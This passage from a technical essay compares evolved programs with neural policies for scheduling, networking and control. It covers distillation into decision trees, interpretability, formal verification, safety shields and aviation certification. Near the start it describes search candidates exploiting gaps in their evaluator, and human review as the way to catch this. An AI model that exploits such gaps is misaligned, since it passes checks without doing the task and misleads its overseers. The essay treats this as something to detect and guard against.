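
A search produces far more code than people can review. In experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, the OpenEvolve search framework generated about 1,500 or more candidate programs within its token budget. Developers in a code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues averaged more than half an hour per review. At that pace, reviewing 1,500 programs of similar length would take over 750 hours.

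Most of those programs will never run in production. A losing candidate can still damage the search by passing an exploit on to its descendants, but output checks and machine reviewers can deal with that. If they wrongly reject a candidate, the search loses one program out of hundreds.

A person who knows the task well enough to notice a missing requirement should read the winning program, the few edits that led to it, and the evaluator. Ideally, this person did not write the evaluator, because someone who missed a gap while writing it may also miss that a program exploits it.

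If the reader finds an exploit in the winning program, the runner-up may not be a safe replacement, because it may use the same exploit. The team then has to fix the evaluator and either rescore the old candidates or search again, and someone has to read the new winner.

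## How opaque is a neural policy by comparison?

Nobody can read a large neural network's weights the way an engineer reads a program, and the argument for readable code depends on this difference. But some neural policies are small enough to work through by hand, and researchers can study a larger network without reading its weights, for example by training a small program to copy it.

### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

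Kohler and colleagues measured both senses of simulatability without human readers. They used the time a computer needs to make one decision as a stand-in for the effort of following that decision, and the code's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it.

They started from neural networks that others had trained on standard test tasks, such as balancing a pole, making a simulated robot walk and playing Atari games. They distilled these networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, which were linear rules, decision trees or small neural networks.

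To compare policies fairly in the same form, Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each one into plain Python that carries out one operation at a time. A policy usually runs as a single call to a software library, which hides the arithmetic and may do much of it in parallel. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

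Their printed example is a linear rule for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. The rule scores each action using the car's position *x* and velocity *v*, then selects the one with the highest score. The two states below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Score | *x* = −0.5, *v* = 0.02 | *x* = −0.5, *v* = −0.02 |
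|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575 | −0.526 | 0.707 |
| Do nothing | −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63 | −0.076 | −0.979 |
| Push right | −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054 | 0.600 | 0.271 |
| Choice | | Push right | Push left |

In both states the rule pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed. A reader can also find where the rule switches by setting the left and right scores equal. At position −0.5, the rule pushes left only when the velocity is below about −0.009, so it pushes a car at rest there to the right.

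A neural network written out in full consists of similar lines, but usually many more of them. Each neuron becomes a line such as *h* = max(0, 0.4*x* − 12*v* + 0.1), again with invented numbers, and later lines combine the results. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but *h* doesn't stand for anything a person chose or named.

#### Trees and small networks

Trees scored as easier to follow than networks when Kohler and colleagues compared running times, but when they compared sizes, a network could score as easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The size result fits computer scientist Zachary Lipton's 2018 argument that a compact network can be easier to take in as a whole than a very deep tree. For example, a full tree with ten levels contains 1,023 tests, although any one decision uses only ten of them. A network with 100 weights uses all of them for every decision,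 but they fit on one page.

No type of policy offered the best trade-off between performance and simplicity on every task. In LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, a small network did best on both measures. In Pong, a tree did best, and only fairly simple policies could solve the game. Always preferring trees to networks would therefore have led to a worse choice in LunarLander.

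Kohler and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how simple a good policy for each task would be. The number of inputs, meaning the values that describe the state, accounted for 81% of the model's predictive weight for running time and 36% for size. Pong has 20 inputs in the version they used. Seaquest, another Atari game, has 180, and none of their distilled policies could solve it.

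This suggests that the Borg function is easy to read partly because its job is narrow and needs only two numbers. If a neural network took the same two numbers, an engineer could plot its score for every combination on a single chart. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) plots a neural policy for swinging up a pendulum this way, with the angle on one axis and the speed on the other. Such charts are harder to draw with three or four inputs and impractical with 20.

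Decima, the data-processing scheduler, has 12,736 weights, far too many for a person to calculate its decisions by hand. If each multiplication took ten seconds and each weight were used only once, a single decision would take about 35 hours.

However, Kohler's two measures both count computation, and a short calculation can still be hard to understand, as with the packing rule c14. The unfolded length of c14 would also depend on how many bins are open. Kohler and colleagues tested no evolved programs, and they acknowledge that their size measure needs more work for programs with loops of varying length, which are common in evolved code.

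### Copying a network into a program

In distillation, the network acts as the teacher and the simpler policy as the student. Kohler and colleagues got their best results on the robot tasks with a standard procedure called DAgger:

1. Run the teacher on the task and record each state with the action the teacher takes.
2. Fit the student to these examples.
3. Let the student control the task. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the teacher never visited.
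4. Look up what the teacher would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the examples.
5. Fit the student again to all the examples, then repeat from step 3.

Stopping after step 2 is simpler but produced worse students. For instance, a good driver never heads for a wall, so a record of good driving contains no examples of steering away from one.

A refinement gives more weight to states in which a mistake would be costly. The weight of a state *s* is

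w(*s*) = V(*s*) − minₐ Q(*s*, *a*)

where V(*s*) is the total reward the teacher can expect from that state, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first. Suppose the expected total is 10 in two states. If the worst action would reduce it to 9 in one state and to −40 in the other, the weights are 1 and 50. The student then tries much harder to copy the teacher in the dangerous state.

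#### A readable racing driver

In 2018, Verma and colleagues extracted a readable racing program from a neural network. They wrote a template based on a standard controller, which corrects the difference between a measurement and a target. Their search then filled in the template's numbers and the conditions for switching between controllers, using states reached while either the program or the network was driving.

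Let *r* be the engine speed on the simulator's scale and *t* the target speed. The program for the accelerator is

acceleration = 3.97(*t* − *r*) + 0.01 · (sum of the last five values of *t* − *r*) + 48.79(*r*₋₁ − *r*)

where *r*₋₁ is the previous reading. The target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. At a steady engine speed of 0.42, the program therefore speeds up in the middle and eases off elsewhere.

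The program had access to 29 sensors, but anyone can see from its code that it uses only two of them to control acceleration. It did not perform as well as the network, however, and much of its form came from the template. Verma and colleagues had already decided what kind of program they would consider interpretable.

#### Closer copies are harder to read

The pendulum study found a short program after four rounds of distillation:

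torque = sin θ · cos(exp(sign(ω + exp(cos θ)² − 1)))

Here θ is the pendulum's angle and ω is its speed of rotation. The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and the outer functions turn these into −0.91 and 0.93. So the program multiplies sin θ by one of two constants, depending on a single test.

After 56 rounds, the search had produced a 121-token program that behaved more like the network than the short version did. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* describes its gain in performance as minor and the program as much less interpretable. The short version is probably better for an operator who plans to deploy the program. An auditor who wants to learn what the network does has a harder choice, because the short version leaves out some of the network's behavior and the long one is hard to read.

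#### Using a network to guide evolution

An evolutionary search can also use a network without trying to copy it. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for scheduling and routing problems. Their system samples states that a candidate program has visited and compares the program's choices with those of a trained network. It then gives a language model examples of where the two disagree to use in revising the program. The system selects the final program only by how well it does the task, so the program can differ from the network wherever that helps.

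On job-shop scheduling, which assigns the steps of many jobs to machines, this feedback shortened the schedules by about 2%, from an average length of 1,849 to 1,812. The network is not needed once the search is over.

Evolved code isn't necessarily easy to understand. Chen and colleagues call their heuristics interpretable, but one that they print contains 27 fractional constants, from 0.00002 to 1.42. Unlike the neurons in a network, its variables have suggestive names, such as `phase_gate` and `sync_term`, but a reader still has to check that the names fit. One penalty includes the factor *load*/(1 + *load*), which appears to respond to how busy a machine is. The factor equals 0.998 at a load of 500 and 0.999 at 1,000, so it is practically constant for loads of that size.

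### A fault in a video-streaming policy

Pensieve is a published neural policy that chooses the quality of an online video. Before the player downloads each chunk of a few seconds, the policy uses recent download speeds and the amount of video in the buffer to pick one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a tool called Metis to distill Pensieve into a decision tree.

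Pensieve hardly ever chose two of the middle bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. One follow-up test used a simulated connection with a constant speed of 3,000 kbps, where the right choice is always 2,850. Three simpler rules settled on it, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise jumped back and forth between 1,850 and 4,300, which gave viewers a worse experience. The distilled tree made the same mistake.

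Meng and colleagues suggest that training caused the fault. Once the policy had found four bitrates that worked reasonably well, it kept choosing them, and training reinforced those choices until the policy almost never chose the other two.

Counting how often Pensieve chose each bitrate was enough to reveal this fault without the tree, and another group had already reported the gap. As with many exploits in evolved programs, people first noticed the problem in the policy's behavior.

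The tree was more useful for the repair. To fix the network, developers would have had to change the reward and retrain for hours or days, without knowing whether the new policy would have the same problem. Meng and colleagues instead duplicated the tree's training examples that had the missing bitrates, until each of those bitrates made up about 1% of the total, and then fitted a new tree. The new tree performed about 1% better on average than the original network, and fitting a tree took less than 40 seconds.

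Developers who distill a network into a decision tree can sometimes correct a fault without retraining the network, if they are willing to deploy the tree instead. This weakens one advantage of evolved code, which is that an engineer can fix a line and rerun the program.

The top two levels of the tree sorted cases by the bitrate of the previous chunk, which existing rules did not do. Meng and colleagues then redesigned Pensieve's network so that this bitrate fed directly into the final layer, and after retraining, its performance rose by 5.1% on average. This improvement in a separate network is good evidence that they had learned something real about the problem from the tree.

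But they printed only the top four levels. The full tree could have up to 1,000 leaves, or end points, and pruning it to 200 reduced performance by less than 0.6%. A person can follow any one decision through a 200-leaf tree, but it is harder to read all the leaves and remember how they fit together. A distilled tree of that size may be harder to understand as a whole than the 25-line c12.

### When the copy differs from the network

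An auditor can learn about a network from a distilled tree only if the two behave alike, including on inputs that nobody used to compare them. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *AI/ML for Network Security* with a distillation tool called Trustee. Most of their examples are classifiers, which label data rather than control anything, but policies can have the same problem.

One published neural network detects whether internet traffic is passing through a VPN, an encrypted connection that hides what a user is doing. It reads the first 784 bytes of a recorded session, and its developers reported nearly perfect accuracy. Trustee produced a decision tree with only three tests, each on a single byte, that agreed with the network on every case in the test set.

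None of the three bytes had anything to do with VPNs, and the network had apparently learned to recognize how someone had saved the data. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups. For example, byte 49 gave the protocol in most VPN recordings but was part of a machine's hardware address in the others.

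This is stronger evidence for distillation than the Pensieve case, because ordinary testing had missed the fault. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training data and contained the same clue. Someone who understood network traffic could see from the tiny tree that something was wrong.

Jacobs and colleagues then tested whether the tree described the network correctly by changing the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble other traffic. If the tree was correct, the network would mislabel every VPN recording. The table shows the network's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector.

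| Bytes changed | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes did not affect the network's performance, because the network could use other information in the same part of the recording. Performance collapsed only when the researchers changed the first 128 bytes. The tree correctly showed that the problem was in the headers but misrepresented how the network used them. If a developer had tried to fix the fault by removing only those three bytes, the network would have kept using the other information.

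Perfect agreement on a test set therefore doesn't guarantee that a tree will match the network on other inputs. In the test set, the three bytes and the other clues always appeared together, so it was impossible to tell from the data which ones the network relied on. The same could happen with a control policy if, say, large jobs always arrived at night during testing. A tree might use the hour to predict a decision that the network based on the job's size.

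#### Using the tree to design a test

Like a program's code, a distilled tree can help people find difficult inputs. Jacobs and colleagues also studied a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that detects attacks on computer networks. They distilled it into a tree of 899 nodes and kept only the three branches that covered the most cases.

These branches and follow-up work showed that two measurements almost perfectly separated Heartbleed attacks from all other traffic. In the training data, the attacker had always left the connection open, which made both measurements unusually large. The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection promptly. The detector had identified every attack in its original test set but missed all the new ones.

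*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial by Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, summarizes the group's work on nine published networking models, including Pensieve. The group calls a model credible if people can trust it to work in new settings and understand when it would fail, and they judged none of the nine credible. In each case they identified a specific problem and traced it to the training data. Outsiders can therefore find serious faults in models whose internal workings they can't read, but this work can't be used to estimate how common such faults are, because the group chose the papers informally and used their own tool.

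Some networks are harder to copy than others. Meng and colleagues note that a decision tree can't faithfully copy a network with internal memory, because the tree uses only the current inputs. Kohler's student policies also performed worse, on average, than the networks they copied on the robot tasks and the Atari games.

The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to deploy the student tree instead of the teacher network. The auditor then reads the policy that will run, just as with evolved code, and any difference from the network affects performance but doesn't make the audit misleading. Metis's trees lost less than 2% in performance on two systems, which many operators would accept. If operators deploy the network instead, the auditor should treat the tree as a source of hypotheses and check each one by changing the network's inputs.

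### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a network while it makes a decision. The best-studied example in reinforcement learning is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Good players have to plan ahead, but nobody had programmed this agent to do so.

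In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in three stages. They first trained probes, simple models that try to read a particular fact, such as where a box will go next, from a network's internal activity. They then followed how the plans formed inside the network. Finally, they altered the activity that represented a plan, and the agent's behavior changed accordingly.

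The last stage matters most, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. If changing a plan inside the network changes what the agent does, the plan helps cause the agent's behavior. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent's method resembles a parallel search that works forward from the current position and backward from the goal at the same time.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the same type of agent's weights and how its internal activity changes over time. From these, it reconstructs much of how the network represents and builds its plans. So people can learn something from the weights of at least some networks.

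These results are impressive, but they offer limited help to someone who has to approve a scheduling policy. Sokoban has a visible board and familiar concepts such as boxes, walls and routes, so researchers had a good idea of what to look for. Choosing probes for a network like Decima would be harder if nobody knew what strategy it had learned. Both studies also set out to explain how the agent plans, not to find the positions in which it fails.

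Much larger networks, such as language models, can be harder to explain fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how these models work, which has proven difficult. The team now favors research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

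Both teams still study what happens inside models and expect partial answers to be useful. Anthropic, for example, uses such methods to investigate why a model misbehaved, even though nobody can explain the whole model. The networks that control schedulers and video players can be millions of times smaller than language models, so the difficulties with language models don't prove that these policies can't be explained more fully. For now, an engineer who has to assess such a policy within a few days will probably learn more by distilling it and testing it on altered inputs than by studying its weights.

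## What can be tested, proved or certified about each?

Testing involves only a policy's behavior, so it works equally well on code and neural networks. Some stronger checks require analyzing the policy's internals, so they depend more on its form.

### Tests that work on both forms

One test is a staged rollout, in which a company gives a new policy control of a few machines, compares them with the rest, and extends the policy to more machines if the results are good.

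Behavioral tests can miss rare failures in both evolved programs and neural policies. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) reports that a neural policy controlling a convoy of four cars failed in 8 of 1,000 simulated runs. If every run has a 0.8% chance of failure, a team that tries only 100 runs has a 45% chance of seeing no failures. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than once in a million runs, a team needs about three million runs without a failure, under conditions that resemble those in service.

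### Tests that need source code

When a policy is source code, an engineer can also test its parts separately. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve policies for a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Two of these policies deal with inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. Inlining avoids the overhead of the call but can make the compiled program larger.

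The policy evolved for speed calculates a cost for each function and recommends inlining if the cost is below a threshold. Among other adjustments, it raises the threshold by 68 for each constant argument. An engineer could move this adjustment into its own function and write a unit test for it, which runs one part of a program in isolation and checks the result. A neural network may spread the same adjustment over many weights, so there would be no separate part to test.

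Coverage tools record which lines and branches run during a set of tests. The speed policy has a branch that lowers the threshold by 22 when a function calls itself. This branch never runs, because the surrounding code rejects such calls before running the evolved function, and a coverage tool would show that it is unused. The search chose the penalty of 22 from a range of 0 to 100, although every value would have had the same effect. An engineer who sees the coverage report can delete the branch or ask why it is there.

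Test coverage provides almost no information about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

However, one test also runs every line of code without branches, such as the Borg function or c14, the packing rule that nobody could fully explain. Coverage is useful for policies built from many separate conditions, such as c12 and the inlining policies, but it can't show whether a formula is sensible.

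### Proving a property of a two-branch rule

As a small example of formal verification, suppose a data center controls its fans with the following rule, invented for illustration, where *T* is an air temperature between 15 and 38 °C:

- If *T* is above 28, run the fans at 5*T* − 90 percent of full power.
- Otherwise, run them at 2*T* − 20 percent.

The operator wants at least 40% power whenever the temperature is 27 °C or more. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas) can check this by looking for a counterexample, a temperature of at least 27 °C at which the power is below 40%.

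The solver checks each branch in turn. In the first, the power is always above 50%, so there is no counterexample. The second branch still applies between 27 and 28 °C, and at 27 °C it gives only 34%. The solver returns 27 °C as a counterexample, so the engineer can see where the rule fails.

The engineer then lowers the switching point from 28 to 26 and runs the solver again. The first branch now covers every temperature from 27 upward and gives at least 45%, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

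### The same proof for a small network

A small neural network can do the same job. Its two hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

*h*₁ = max(0, *T* − 16)

*h*₂ = max(0, *T* − 26)

fan power = 10 + 3*h*₁ + 2*h*₂

Each unit is either on or off, so a solver has up to four cases to check.

| First unit | Second unit | Temperature | Fan power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
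| Off | Off | 15 to 16 | 10 |
| On | Off | 16 to 26 | 3*T* − 38 |
| Off | On | Impossible | – |
| On | On | Above 26 | 5*T* − 90 |

Only the last case includes temperatures of 27 °C or more, and in that case the power is at least 45%. The network also has the property, and proving it is no harder than for the two-branch rule, because a solver can treat a ReLU as an if-statement.

The difficulty comes from the number of units. Ten units have 1,024 possible combinations of on and off. Most of the networks Zhu and colleagues trained had 440 hidden units, which allow about 10¹³² combinations. Code can have the same problem, since 20 independent if-statements in a row create about a million paths. But c12's conditions form a single chain with nine possible outcomes, which is typical of short handwritten rules as well.

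#### Avoiding the full list of cases

Network verifiers avoid checking every combination, commonly by calculating the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. For temperatures from 27 to 38 °C, *h*₁ lies between 11 and 22 and *h*₂ between 1 and 12. The fan power must therefore be between 45% and 100%, which proves the property in one step.

These bounds can be too loose. Suppose another output of the network is *h*₁ − *h*₂. In this temperature range it always equals 10, because the two units rise together. But combining the bounds as if the units were independent gives a range from 11 − 12 = −1 to 22 − 1 = 21. A verifier using these bounds would fail to prove that the output is positive, although it always is.

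Splitting the range in half narrows the bounds to 4.5 and 15.5, both from 27 to 32.5 °C and in the upper half, so two smaller checks prove the property. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the policy.

### How far neural verification has come

Kohler and colleagues measured this growth on small ReLU networks they had distilled from larger ones. For each task they generated 500 random queries, each a check of whether any state in one range could lead to an action in another. For a lunar lander, a useful query would be whether the policy ever pushes downward near the ground. For the queries where the solver proved that no such state exists, solving time rose roughly exponentially with network size.

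They didn't time decision trees, because trees need different software and the comparison would have been unfair. They make the same objection to an earlier study that reported faster proofs for trees than for networks. They used random queries, which measure only how long proofs take. They say that choosing queries that cover all the real risks is an open problem.

For larger networks, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field into checks of single decisions and checks of longer sequences. Tools for single decisions are the most mature. They can prove, for instance, that a robot never drives forward when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly wrong. Proving such properties is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

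Some tools try to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. Such a map is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample, but computing it exactly takes much longer. The survey includes the following results for ReLU policies.

| Task | Method | Share of unsafe inputs found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 6,352 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Approximate | 90.8% | 12.8 seconds |
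| Lunar lander | Approximate | 75.1% | 85 seconds |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | Approximate | 78.7% | 656 seconds |

The approximate method is about 500 times faster on the first task but misses roughly 9% of the unsafe inputs. That is good enough to show engineers where to retrain a policy or add a safeguard, but it doesn't prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

Sequences of decisions are even harder to check. A policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still end up in a dangerous state as small errors add up. Checking for this requires a model of how the system responds to each action, and the number of possible futures grows quickly. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck and note that the field has no standard benchmarks. Checking policies that have internal memory or are built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models,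 remains an open problem.

Proving what happens over time requires a model of the environment for a program too, although code can make each step simpler to analyze.

### When code is hard to verify

Loops are one common obstacle to proof. The inlining policy that Magellan evolved to reduce program size loops through every instruction in a function and adds 1, 2 or 3 points for each, depending on its type. A solver can't list every possible function, because a function can have any number of instructions. It needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. One that is easy to find here is that the total after *n* instructions is between *n* and 3*n*. In more complicated loops, finding a useful invariant can be the hardest part of the proof.

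Computer arithmetic can also differ from ordinary arithmetic. The size policy starts with a threshold of 25. It subtracts 20 for some functions that programmers have marked for small size, and another 5 for functions with more than five blocks of code. Each subtraction is written as max(0, *a* − *b*), apparently to keep the threshold from going below zero.

This protection doesn't work, because the threshold is an unsigned number, which can't be negative. Subtracting too much makes it wrap around to a very large number, and the program compares it with zero only after the subtraction. The current constants cause no problem, since 25 − 20 − 5 is zero. But if an engineer raised the last penalty from 5 to 6, some functions without arguments would get a threshold of 4,294,967,295, and the policy would recommend inlining them however large they were.

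A reader could easily miss this because the code looks protected. A solver that treats the threshold as an ordinary whole number would also miss it, but one that models 32-bit arithmetic would find it after the change. Verification works well here because an engineer can rerun the proof whenever someone edits a constant.

Formulas can be hard to verify even without loops. Solvers work best with sums and comparisons, and polynomials take more effort. The EoH packing rule contains exponentials and a square root, which usually require approximations. Zhu and colleagues had to replace some terms in their pendulum equations with polynomials before they could prove anything about the pendulum.

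Calls to outside libraries also complicate proofs. Magellan's speed policy calls other parts of the compiler to estimate how often a piece of code runs. A proof can let these estimates take any value, but then the solver may report failures that could never happen. The alternative is for the proof to include the code that produces the estimates, which is much longer than the policy.

A short evolved rule with a few simple conditions is easier to verify than a network with hundreds of units. This is because of the rule's size and structure, so it isn't true of every evolved program. A tiny ReLU network can be easier to verify than a short formula full of exponentials, and a 1,000-line program can be harder to verify than either.

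### A verified program that overrides a network

Engineers can use a verified program to keep an unverified neural network within safe limits. Zhu and colleagues distilled each of their neural policies into a much simpler program, then proved that this program keeps the system safe. In deployment, the network controls the system, and the program takes over only when the network's next action would lead outside the region covered by the proof.

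The proof uses a function *E* of the system's state, which has to meet three conditions:

1. *E* is positive in every unsafe state.
2. *E* is zero or negative in every starting state.
3. *E* never increases when the program controls the system.

A system can never reach an unsafe state if some function *E* of its state is at or below zero at the start, is above zero in every unsafe state, and never rises as the system runs. For an invented example, let *x* be the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its target. The room starts within 1 degree of the target, more than 3 degrees is unsafe, and the program reduces the difference by a fifth at each step. The function *E* = *x*² − 4 meets all three conditions. It is at most −3 at the start and above 5 in every unsafe state, and it can't rise because *x*² never grows.

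Suppose a network controls the room. If its next action would bring the difference to 1.5 degrees, *E* is −1.75 and the action goes ahead. If it would bring the difference to 2.5 degrees, *E* is 2.25 and the program acts instead. The room might have been fine with a difference of 2.5 degrees, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The table shows five of the tasks. No run was unsafe with the program in place.

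| Task | Unsafe runs, network alone | Times the program took over | Steps to settle, network with program | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center cooling | 0 | 0 | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car convoy | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

On the pendulum task, the program took over for 65 out of five million decisions and prevented all 60 unsafe runs. The network and program together also settled faster than the program alone on all 15 tasks. So an operator who needs a guarantee doesn't have to give up the network's performance by deploying only the program. The extra computing time was under 10% on every task except the oscillator, where it was 21%.

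The verified programs are not always easy to read. The pendulum's program has three branches, each returning a simple sum such as −17.28 times the angle minus 10.09 times the speed of rotation. But the conditions for choosing between them are polynomials with 13 terms and coefficients as large as 115,496. A solver can prove that this program is safe even though few people could say what its conditions mean.

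Finding *E* also takes some trial and error, because the user has to choose the highest power allowed in the polynomial. For one version of the pendulum task, a limit of 2 produced no proof within two hours, while a limit of 4 produced one in 23 seconds. For the eight-car convoy, which has 16 variables, a limit of 2 worked but a limit of 8 ran out of time.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the system is modeled. If the real pendulum is heavier than the modeled one, or an outside force exceeds the limit assumed in the proof, the program may fail. Marzari and colleagues add that such safeguards shift the work of verification rather than remove it, particularly when the safeguard is itself a neural network.

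### Checking what is allowed before calling the policy

A simpler arrangement gives the policy a choice only among options that are already acceptable. For the speed policy, Magellan's compiler handles each call in this order:

1. If a programmer has forbidden inlining for the function, or the function calls itself, leave the call alone.
2. If inlining is technically impossible, leave the call alone.
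3. If a programmer has required inlining, inline the function.
4. In all other cases, follow the evolved policy.

An inlined function behaves the same as the original call, so a bad recommendation can make the compiled program larger or slower but can't make it produce wrong results. Chen, Novikov and colleagues say that the compiler's output is always correct for any policy that integrates successfully. They took this arrangement from the compiler's existing support for neural policies, so those policies have the same protection.

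Evolved C++ code runs inside the compiler, so a reviewer should check that it doesn't change the program being compiled. The function could do this through the reference it receives to the call it is judging. The published policies only read from that reference, but a legality check alone can't ensure that a new policy does the same. Someone has to confirm this for each new policy or give the policy a read-only copy. Magellan's more limited version supplies 38 ready-made measurements, the same kind of input that the network gets.

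Every branch of the program in Hu and colleagues' factory scheduler ends in one of five rules that factories already use, so the scheduler can't apply any other rule, whatever the weights in its conditions. Other researchers have trained neural networks to choose among such rules, and those networks have the same limit.

#### How much of the safety comes from the surroundings?

In each of these systems, something other than the policy's form prevents the worst failures, such as the feasibility check in Borg. Replacing an opaque policy with a readable one therefore adds little protection against them.

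Readable code can still help with the remaining problems, which are mostly poor performance but can be serious. For example, a scheduler that always picks a machine with enough room may waste so much capacity that an urgent job has nowhere to run.

Such a check is possible only when the designer can state precisely what is unacceptable, detect it before the action takes effect and provide a safe alternative. It is easy to check whether a machine has enough free memory, but hard to check whether today's placements will cause a shortage tomorrow. When no check is possible, the operator depends much more on testing, reading and verifying the policy itself.

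### What an aviation auditor would require

Aircraft software needs official approval, which data-center schedulers and compilers usually don't, and its rules show what a demanding auditor wants to see. Under DO-178C, the main standard for this software, developers break written requirements down into more detailed ones and link each of these to the code that implements it. They then test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run.

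The standard sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures down to E for those with no effect on safety. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. Developers would have to remove Magellan's unused penalty for functions that call themselves.

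Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain that neural networks don't fit these rules because training data determines much of what a network does. As a result, no written requirement describes its behavior in detail, and nobody can link a particular weight to a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

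#### Does an evolved constant meet a tracing rule?

Evolved code fits the standard better because engineers can trace every line to a requirement, but its constants are harder to justify. For example, Magellan's speed policy lowers its threshold by 21% when the calling function has more than 9,207 instructions, and the code contains no explanation for that limit.

A developer could write the requirement "reduce the threshold by 21% above 9,207 instructions" afterwards and link it to the line of code. This would complete the paperwork, but the requirement would only repeat the code, so it couldn't reveal a mistake. DO-178C allows requirements that don't follow from a higher-level one if developers justify them and include them in the safety assessment. The actual justification here is that 9,207 scored well on the benchmark, which is the same kind of evidence that supports a network's weights.

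An evolved constant can satisfy a tracing rule without serving the rule's purpose. A better justification for the constant would show that safety doesn't depend on its exact value. The search could choose any limit from 1,000 to 10,000, so an engineer could try to prove that the policy is acceptable for every value in that range. Magellan's legality check already does this for correctness, because the compiled program gives the right answers whatever the constant is.

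A team could examine each of the speed policy's 10 tuned values, but examining Decima's thousands of weights one at a time would achieve nothing. One of the speed policy's values, a multiplier for frequently executed calls, ended at 10, the highest the search could try, which suggests that someone should test a wider range.

### Where European guidance stands

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for machine learning. Its approach, called learning assurance, adds checks on the training data, the training process and the finished model's performance on new cases. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first exclude machine learning from level A and B software and accept only models trained offline on labeled examples, which rules out policies trained by reinforcement learning.

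EASA is still developing its AI rules. It published a first formal proposal in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second, planned for 2026, would apply the first to the different areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a draft of its next guidance paper, with comments open until August 12. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to more autonomous systems.

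In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual cases. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network meets the agency's rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the final decision. Its software is at level D, which means a failure would have only minor effects. A network can therefore qualify for a modest role if its developers supply other kinds of evidence.

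For now, evolved code could have an advantage in aviation if regulators treat it as ordinary software, because the existing software standard covers all levels. They might not. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that behavior learned from data may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. This could also apply to evolved code, since a search that selects programs by their benchmark scores takes much of their behavior from data.

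The same paper suggests that regulators might not require separate approval for an AI tool, such as the proposer, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A separate team could meet this condition by reviewing and testing the final code. The evaluator's score would not count as independent verification, because the search selected the program for scoring well on those same tests.

### Does the EU AI Act apply to evolved code?

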